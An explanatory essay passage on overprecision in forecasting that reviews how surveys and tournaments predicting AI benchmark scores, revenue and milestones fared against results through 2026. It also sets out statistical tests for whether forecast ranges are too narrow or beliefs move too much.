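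The theory of guessing is also unsettled, and Quillien (2025) develops a rival to Dorst and Mandelkern's account. According to a summary on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, the guess "red or blue" conveys a set of probabilities in which blue is more likely than yellow. If ranges work similarly, an evaluator might give "35% to 45%" to show which scores are most likely, without claiming how often the score will fall in that range.

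### Overlooking ways to be wrong

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes the more general explanation that people are overprecise because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong. Physicists at the Large Electron Positron collider couldn't include the effect of local trains in their error bars until someone thought of it. Similarly, an evaluator may allow for a model being slightly better or worse than expected, but not for a bug in the test, a change in the scoring or a new tool that doubles the model's score. Since no finite mind can think of everything, the problem should affect any thinking system, including AI models.

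This theory is plausible but difficult to test, because almost any range that misses can count as evidence that its author neglected something. It does imply that people should become less overprecise if they have to consider more possibilities. Hu and Simmons (2019) quote Moore making this argument for methods that ask people for a probability for every possible outcome.

An earlier result seems to conflict with any theory in which people imagine too few possibilities. In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance processes whose true probabilities are known. In one, a ball bounces through rows of pegs and lands in one of several bins, usually near the middle. Participants spread their probabilities too widely, giving the unlikely bins too much and the likely bins too little. They did this less after experience with the process or when the researchers presented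 the uncertainty as a lack of knowledge instead of as chance.

Yet when Moore, Carter and Yang checked hit rates, ranges based on the same beliefs contained too few of the outcomes. Both results can be true if people put their ranges in the wrong place. Suppose a model's scores on repeated runs of a test nearly all fall between 45 and 55, and an evaluator predicts 52 to 68. The evaluator's range is wider than the real spread but misses most of the runs. A calibrated range would have to cover both the variation between runs and the evaluator's error about where the scores are centred.

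In experiments on everyday quantities, such as incomes and temperatures, Soll and colleagues found that people's probabilities were on average only slightly more concentrated than the real distributions. But people failed to spread their probabilities further to allow for their own ignorance.

Their third experiment separated the two parts. One group of participants chose which of five categories (of commuting times in Atlanta, for example) was the most common, and estimated the chance that a random person would be in it. Another group estimated the share of people in the most common category, whichever that was. The first group should have given lower numbers, because they might have chosen the wrong category, but the averages were almost the same, at 41% and 42%. The second group was nearly right, since the largest category held 41% of people on average. The categories the first group chose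 held only 28%.

These participants took some account of their ignorance, since those who had little confidence in their choice of category gave lower probabilities. But those who were very confident gave higher probabilities than the second group did, which can't be right, because even complete certainty about the category would only make the two questions equivalent. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. Reminding participants of their ignorance, by asking how confident they were in their choice of category, didn't change the average probability.

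Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with repeated test runs. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the evaluator's uncertainty about its true average has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is 5 points (since 3² + 4² = 5²), and a 90% interval for the next run should extend about 8 points either side of the best guess. An evaluator who allows only for the variation between runs will extend it by about 5 points, and the range will contain the next score only 68% of the time.

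## How did forecasts of AI benchmark scores turn out?

People who forecast AI progress could easily make the mistakes described so far. Several groups have collected such forecasts and later compared them with the results. Some of the forecasts are only medians or single predictions, so overprecision can be seen only in those given as full probability distributions or ranges.

### The Hypermind contest

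In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, and his research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 participants gave full probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to cause mistakes.

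| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

If the four questions were independent, calibrated 90% intervals would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. The MATH forecast also missed by a wide margin. The group expected the best score to reach about 52% in 2025, but the best score was already close to that in 2022.

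The contest's design may partly explain the forecasters' misses. Prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, later guessed there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have been inside the 90% interval without that limit. The limit is a weaker explanation for the miss on MATH, where Lifland hadn't used the full width available. He was 90% sure that the result would have been above the top of the range even with a more flexible tool.

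Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. They used software that did not limit the width of their distribution, and the June 2022 score was already at about its 75th percentile.

The size of the MATH miss depended partly on luck. A model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If they had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. A sensible range therefore had to cover both a year without a breakthrough and a year with one. A similar jump had already happened on an older language benchmark called LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction.

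Some forecasters did better in the next round. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the personal forecasts Steinhardt had published a year earlier. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasts included the MATH result in their range but were again far too low on MMLU, although its forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's reasoning. Two results near the middle of a forecaster's distributions are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about whether the distributions were the right width, since much narrower ones would also have included them.

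### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. The researchers gave the years by which they thought each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the group's answers in 2023 and found them surprisingly good. The median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. The only range that failed was for the video game Angry Birds, where the researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players by then, but it hadn't.

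Alexander calls these 90% intervals, but like the finance chiefs' ranges, they run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which makes them 80% intervals. By that standard, the researchers look, if anything, too cautious.

However, about two thirds of the milestones hadn't happened yet when Alexander graded them, and an open milestone can't count as a miss until its 90% year has passed. Some of the forecasts now look too late. The researchers' median date for AI proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 2066. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

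Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and a mostly new group of researchers. This time nine milestones happened before their median forecast dates, eight of them before the year by which researchers gave them a 10% chance of happening. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027.

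ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five of the milestones, which the researchers' median forecasts had put between four and ten years away. Missing eight out of nine milestones is a very poor record, but ChatGPT accounted for five of the misses, so they amount to far fewer than eight separate surprises.

The contrast between the two surveys suggests that the first group was partly lucky. Alexander thinks researchers tend to pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. A guess of "about six years" was right for several milestones in 2016 but badly wrong for the same milestones in 2022.

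The 2016 answers also depended heavily on wording. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. The median was 2138 when she asked when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions are nearly the same, so a range around either date that excludes the other is probably too narrow.

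### Two forecasting tournaments

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, whose users make forecasts as a hobby and sometimes for prizes. Unlike the researchers in Grace's surveys, these users were practised forecasters. They gave full probability distributions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

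Prieto calculated the percentile at which each result fell in the combined forecast. If forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of results should fall in each tenth of their forecast distributions. The results across all 69 questions were consistent with that even spread. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the overall results.

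The forecasts that were too high showed a clearer sign of overprecision. Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, results should be between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. The statistical test that found no overall problem is not very sensitive at the extremes, where overprecision causes problems.

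Metaculus users also did worse on AI than on their other subjects. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this kind on the site. About 30% of the AI forecasts did no better than an even spread.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics gave probabilities and distributions for 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of them were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

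| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. They are obviously linked, since the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four about a 1 in 32,000 chance of happening. However closely they are linked, the chance can't exceed that of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the same limits are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

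The superforecasters' early answers were worse. In the tournament's opening stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, which AI passed within a year. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, after news of Minerva spread.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they overestimated at least 30-fold how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

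### The 2025 survey and *AI 2027*

At the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025. It recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers and to expect rapid progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. AI Digest asked everyone for a median and let them add an 80% interval. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results, including how often the intervals contained the actual outcome.

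| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
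| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

This is the best evidence on how often individual AI forecasters' ranges contain the true value. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 ranges (81%) included the actual score, almost exactly the share expected of 80% intervals. Even on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, 70% of the ranges contained the actual score.

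This result may not generalise. Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a usable range, and those who did may think harder about uncertainty than those who didn't. The 684 ranges were also for only five results, all from the same year. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and if it calculated the hit rate from the old figure, the true rate could be lower.

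The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly by coincidence, because forecasts that were too low and too high offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, while those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

Revenue was the worst miss, both for the median and for the ranges. AI Digest had given participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. (The survey also had questions about OpenAI's risk categories, on which participants had mixed success.)

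Three staff at the AI Futures Project ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of the survey's 413 forecasters, though each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress. The organisation is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence. Events mostly moved more slowly than the scenario's many numerical predictions.

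In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had described. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

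The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. They grouped similar predictions first. Without that step, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They also found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they had published. The two ratios differ because the graph contained an error.

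We can't tell from *AI 2027* whether its authors were overprecise, because it is a scenario and gives no ranges. Todd points out that it showed the outcome they considered most likely, which was earlier than their median. If a project could be delayed by many years but sped up by only a few months, it will usually finish later than the date a careful forecaster considers most likely.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

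The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. For quantities such as benchmark scores, participants usually gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so each person's outer two figures form a 50% interval. For yes-or-no questions, they gave a probability.

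One of the first questions was about the highest score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. The best score the panelists saw was 19%. The table shows the median expert's answer at each percentile. The results are from Todd, who is also on the panel.

| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
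| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The first forecast did fairly well, since 40% is just inside the typical range. Nine months later, the score had passed the upper figures for both 2027 and 2030. The question asked for the highest score achieved by each date, so lower scores from later models can't reduce the answer.

A result should land above a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but this one was far above it. A bell curve fitted to the typical expert's figures for 2027 gives about a 5% chance of a score of 94% or more, and AI reached that score 15 months early. Members of the public had a median forecast of 38% for 2027 and a typical range of 28% to 50%. The same calculation applied to their forecasts gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000, although a bell curve is unreliable that far from the median.

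Murphy and colleagues published the median of each percentile but not the share of individual ranges that contained the actual score. Some experts may have given ranges much wider than the typical 38% to 70%, including ranges that contained 94%. The panel's figures are therefore less direct evidence of individual overprecision than the hit rates from AI Digest's survey.

The panel also underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems on which the median expert predicted 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, the median expert's forecast for 2030. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each extra solution added almost seven points. Anyone forecasting scores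 on such a small test needs a wide range, even if they know exactly how good the models will be.

The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These seven problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and only one had been solved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave an even later median date, about 2054, for AI solving a problem of this kind.

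The 10% forecast for 2027 will probably earn an excellent score despite OpenAI's solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication, so it can't approve OpenAI's solution before September 2028. Mayland noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

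The official answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", and a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, where zero is perfect. Nobody can tell from the forecast alone whether an expert who gave 10% doubted AI's ability or had read the question's detailed rules. The forecasts for 2030 are a better test, because the wait could be over by then.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, went out of date even faster. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. This exceeded the public's median less than three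 weeks after the survey opened.

People who follow AI closely made similar errors. In mid-January 2026, the researcher behind the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that the time horizon at 50% success would rise from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, this forecast of a roughly fivefold increase already looked clearly too low, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

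Todd compared many of these forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

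Todd's review is useful but informal. It covers forecasts that Todd chose and mostly compares medians with results. Many of the misses also share a cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, and the faster trend continued.

Todd also gave ranges, and three of the five scored so far contained the result or looked likely to, including one of about 5 to 9 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026. The other two were far too low. On FrontierMath, Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI passed 32% a year early. Todd blames part of the error on assuming that every benchmark point takes the same amount of progress. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so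 a gain of only two points may soon be followed by a gain of ten.

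## Were those ranges too narrow, or only centred in the wrong place?

Many of these forecasts missed, but a miss alone does not show overprecision, because a sensible range can also miss by chance. Knowing how many separate surprises caused the misses helps to tell whether the ranges were too narrow. Some checks also work before anyone knows the outcome.

### Counting the surprises

The Hypermind group's two misses in four, on MATH and MMLU, may be weaker evidence of overprecision than they would be if the questions were independent. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four independent questions only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one advance in language models could push both scores above their ranges. In that case the contest is closer to three questions with one miss, and a calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of three 27%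 of the time (1 − 0.9³).

One miss in three independent questions is much weaker evidence of overprecision than two misses in four. Suppose an overprecise forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, as in many laboratory studies. This forecaster is about eight times as likely as a calibrated one to miss exactly two of four questions (37.5% against 4.9%), but only about 1.5 times as likely to miss exactly one of three (37.5% against 24.3%). The real contest probably falls somewhere between these cases, since the two language benchmarks were related but not identical.

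If forecasters' ranges had been well centred but too narrow, results would have landed above them about as often as below. Almost every group that Todd reviewed expected too little progress, which suggests that their ranges were centred in the wrong place.

Hypermind's form limited how wide a forecast could be. Such a limit can also make people look more certain than they are, so a study of overprecision needs a form that accepts any width.

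Selective memory is another problem, because people retell surprising failures more often than dull successes. The 2016 survey of AI researchers had only one failed range by Alexander's count, so a history of famous forecasting mistakes would leave it out. If ten calibrated groups each held a contest with four independent questions, there would be a 42% chance that at least one group missed two or more. Someone who heard only about that group would wrongly think forecasters were overprecise.

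### Allowing for a wrong centre

A 90% interval is a claim about where the result will fall, so it has to be wide enough to allow for the centre being wrong. This is the usual reply to a forecaster who misses and says that the range was wide enough but in the wrong place. If the errors in an evaluator's past central forecasts have a standard deviation of about 10 points, a forecast centred on 40% needs a 90% interval of about 24% to 56%. A range of 35% to 45% is too narrow, however good the reasons for choosing 40%.

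This reply is right, but not every miss is a sign of overprecision. A calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges still miss one time in ten, and in hindsight each of those misses will look like a badly centred range. The error has to recur across independent surprises before it shows that the forecaster should have given wider ranges.

Forecasters can also easily allow for error on only one side. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters started with a computer model's output, then adjusted it for things the model might have missed. Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, so he cut them to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland also moved the dates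 later to allow for unknown mistakes.

Both of them treated unknown errors as a reason to expect later dates. Lifland had some reason to, because a similar adjustment to an earlier model had later looked sensible. But an unknown error can just as easily make a forecast too late as too early, and allowing only for later dates moves the centre of the range as well as widening it. Less than three months later, the group concluded that AI progress was much faster than its model had predicted.

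### Ranges that can't all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half of the questions asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. On one of these, the ranges conflicted so much that at most half of them could be right.

Before the outcome is known, anyone can calculate the maximum number of evaluators who could be right. It is the largest number of ranges that contain any single value. If ten evaluators predict a benchmark score, and five give ranges entirely below 50% while the other five give ranges entirely above it, at most five can be right.

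One question on which half or more of the ranges miss is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the group was overprecise. Calibrated people's 90% intervals miss 10% of the time on average, and they can miss together when everyone relies on the same mistaken idea. This can happen on at most one question in five, or the average would exceed 10%. Carlini asked for about 15 ranges, so a calibrated group could have up to three such questions. A better test would calculate the largest share of ranges that could contain the answer to each question, then average those shares. If the average were below 90%, the group would be overprecise whatever the answers turned out to be.

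### Disagreement among experts

Murphy and colleagues measured disagreement more systematically on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They estimated a pooled distribution for each question, which is the average of the panelists' probability distributions. It includes the disagreement between panelists as well as each one's own doubt. The two parts add up when each is expressed as a variance, the square of a standard deviation:

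variance of the pooled distribution = average variance of individual forecasts + variance of the individual centres.

Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from the experts' own doubt and 51% from disagreement between them. Among the public, only 37% came from their own doubt.

The panel's forecasts for driverless cars illustrate the difference. Panelists predicted the percentage of American ride-hailing trips that the cars would provide in 2030. The table shows the typical panelist's 50% range (the medians of all panelists' 25th and 75th percentiles) and the 50% range of the pooled distribution.

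| Group | Typical individual range | Pooled range | Variation due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8% to 35% | 6.9% to 46.1% | 47% |
| Superforecasters | 4% to 20% | 3% to 25% | 48% |
| Public | 5% to 20% | 4% to 31% | 66% |

A quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 40% or more, which is above the top of the typical expert's range. Typical experts therefore left out many of their peers' best guesses.

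To see what this implies for hit rates, suppose that all the distributions are normal and every expert is equally uncertain. If the pooled variance is 100, individual uncertainty contributes 49 and disagreement between experts contributes 51. Each expert's standard deviation is then 7, so their 50% range extends about 4.7 (0.674 × 7) either side of their centre.

Now suppose outcomes follow the pooled distribution. The gap between a randomly chosen expert's centre and the outcome then has a variance of 51 + 100 = 151, or a standard deviation of about 12.3. The expert's range contains the outcome only if this gap is less than 4.7, which happens about 30% of the time. The same calculation for the public gives about 25%.

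The 30% figure assumes that outcomes follow the pooled distribution, and they may not. If the experts' errors tend to cancel out, outcomes will land closer to the panel's average than that distribution implies, and the experts' 50% ranges will contain them more than 30% of the time. But even if every outcome landed exactly on the panel's average, only about 49% of the experts' ranges would contain it, because so many are centred more than 4.7 away from it. Only 39% of the public's ranges would.

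Under these assumptions, the experts' ranges can be wide enough only if the panel's average is essentially never wrong, but the panel's FrontierMath forecasts, for example, were far too low. This is good reason to think the typical panelist's ranges are too narrow, although the calculation is simplified. Forecasts of percentages are often lopsided, and a few extreme answers can make disagreement look larger than it is. Some panelists may also have disagreed only because they read the question differently.

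The result also seems to conflict with AI Digest's survey, in which 81% of participants' 80% intervals for benchmarks contained the actual score. But they chose to give a range and were forecasting only about a year ahead, whereas many of the panel's questions are about 2030 or 2040. People may not widen their ranges enough for such distant dates.

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that disagreement among experts follows professional lines. When they compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This makes it harder to justify narrow ranges on the grounds that experts knew something that the people who disagreed with them didn't, as an economist might if computer scientists misunderstood how businesses adopt technology.

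### How far beliefs move

Another test is how people revise their probabilities. A forecaster who expects to lower a probability tomorrow should lower it today, so revisions to a well-judged probability should average out to zero. People who are too certain break this rule, because their probabilities later move back towards 50% on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. They measure the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. If someone updates correctly, their average movement must equal the average fall in their uncertainty.

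Suppose someone watches two coin tosses and reports the chance that both will land heads, starting at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement (the sum of squared changes) is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, which always falls to zero after both tosses.

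The rule works for any kind of evidence. If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

For a forecaster who updates correctly, *q* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a probability above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. Too much movement therefore means someone's probabilities tend to move back towards 50%, as they would if the earlier ones were too extreme. Overreacting to news and forgetting older evidence can both cause this pattern.

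Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters from the geopolitical competition described earlier. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event also tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a lasting personal habit. But in a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes.

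The test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin proved that when a forecast on a single question starts at 50%, someone who updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. A swing from 30% to 70% adds only 0.16, so passing that limit would take 13 such swings. For collections of forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3. They also showed that one forecaster's record on one question can never prove that the forecaster moved too little, because evidence sometimes arrives in a long series of tiny steps.

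The test also doesn't work if forecasters give only their best guesses. Moving repeatedly from 0.01 to 0.99 and back would be very strange for a probability, but it could be reasonable for a best guess about a quantity that might lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. To judge such changes, a researcher needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was each time.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

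This is a problem for judging forecasts of when AI will reach human level, because the best-known records are often lists of median dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task. They went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then to December 2030 by January 2026. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median about a year and a half earlier. These large swings could be reasonable for someone whose range covers several decades.

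METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast in their latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In their August forecasts, even the version of their model with the fastest progress, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

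If the speed-up is real, the probability assigned to it should rise from 4% or less to 100%. That is a movement (squared change) of at least 0.92, about 24 times the starting uncertainty of 0.038. This ratio only restates that something with a 1-in-25 chance happened. The group makes many forecasts, and this one attracted attention because it failed.

The speed-up is also an estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end of that range, AI's contribution would be less than 1.7 times, and the model's forecast might not have failed.

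The group also changed its forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

Those statements cover different periods, so they don't provide the two probabilities that the test requires. If a forecaster's probability of this happening by the end of 2027 rose from 25% to 60%, for example, the movement would be 0.12 and uncertainty would rise from 0.19 to 0.24. We would expect this pattern from someone who had been too sure that it wouldn't happen by then, but a calibrated forecaster who receives surprising news will show it too. With one revision of this size every quarter, total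 movement would take about six years to reach 3.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already described their faster progress. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%. If he is right, some forecasters changed their forecasts too little before November and too much afterwards, and the two errors could partly cancel out in the test.

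The August forecasts do contain a clearer sign of unjustified confidence. The AI Futures Project used three methods to predict when an automated coder would arrive, based on the length of tasks AI could complete, how much it sped up programmers, and AI company revenue. The methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Because that bias could have affected every method, their agreement is weak evidence, just as two misses with the same cause are.

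The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may eventually provide better data for the movement test. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panelists how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact by 2040, as it had in summer 2025. Experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations. Hundreds of people are revising their probabilities, so total movement could soon reach 3, and the test would not have to wait until 2040. But most panelists follow the same news, so their revisions will provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent ones.

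## How well do people predict what a particular AI system will do?

Most of the forecasts discussed so far were about systems that didn't exist yet. People still make large errors when predicting what an existing model will do, even though this should be easier because they can try the model first and don't have to guess how fast research will go. The main studies of these predictions collected single figures or probabilities instead of ranges, so they provide only limited evidence about overprecision.

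### A game about GPT-4

Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, turned the problem into an online game. Players saw a series of tasks and gave the probability that GPT-4, as OpenAI first released it, would get each one right. The tasks included naming the capital of France, solving a crossword clue and finding the best move in a chess position. (Carlini's later survey about 2027 and 2030 asked for 90% intervals, but the game did not.)

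The game scores players by log-loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the player gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. Suppose a player gives GPT-4 a 90% chance of solving a crossword clue. If GPT-4 solves it, the loss is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. If it fails, the player had given that outcome 10%, so the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.303. An answer of 50% gives a loss of 0.693 either way. Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it has no upper limit, so it penalizes people who are nearly certain and wrong much more heavily.

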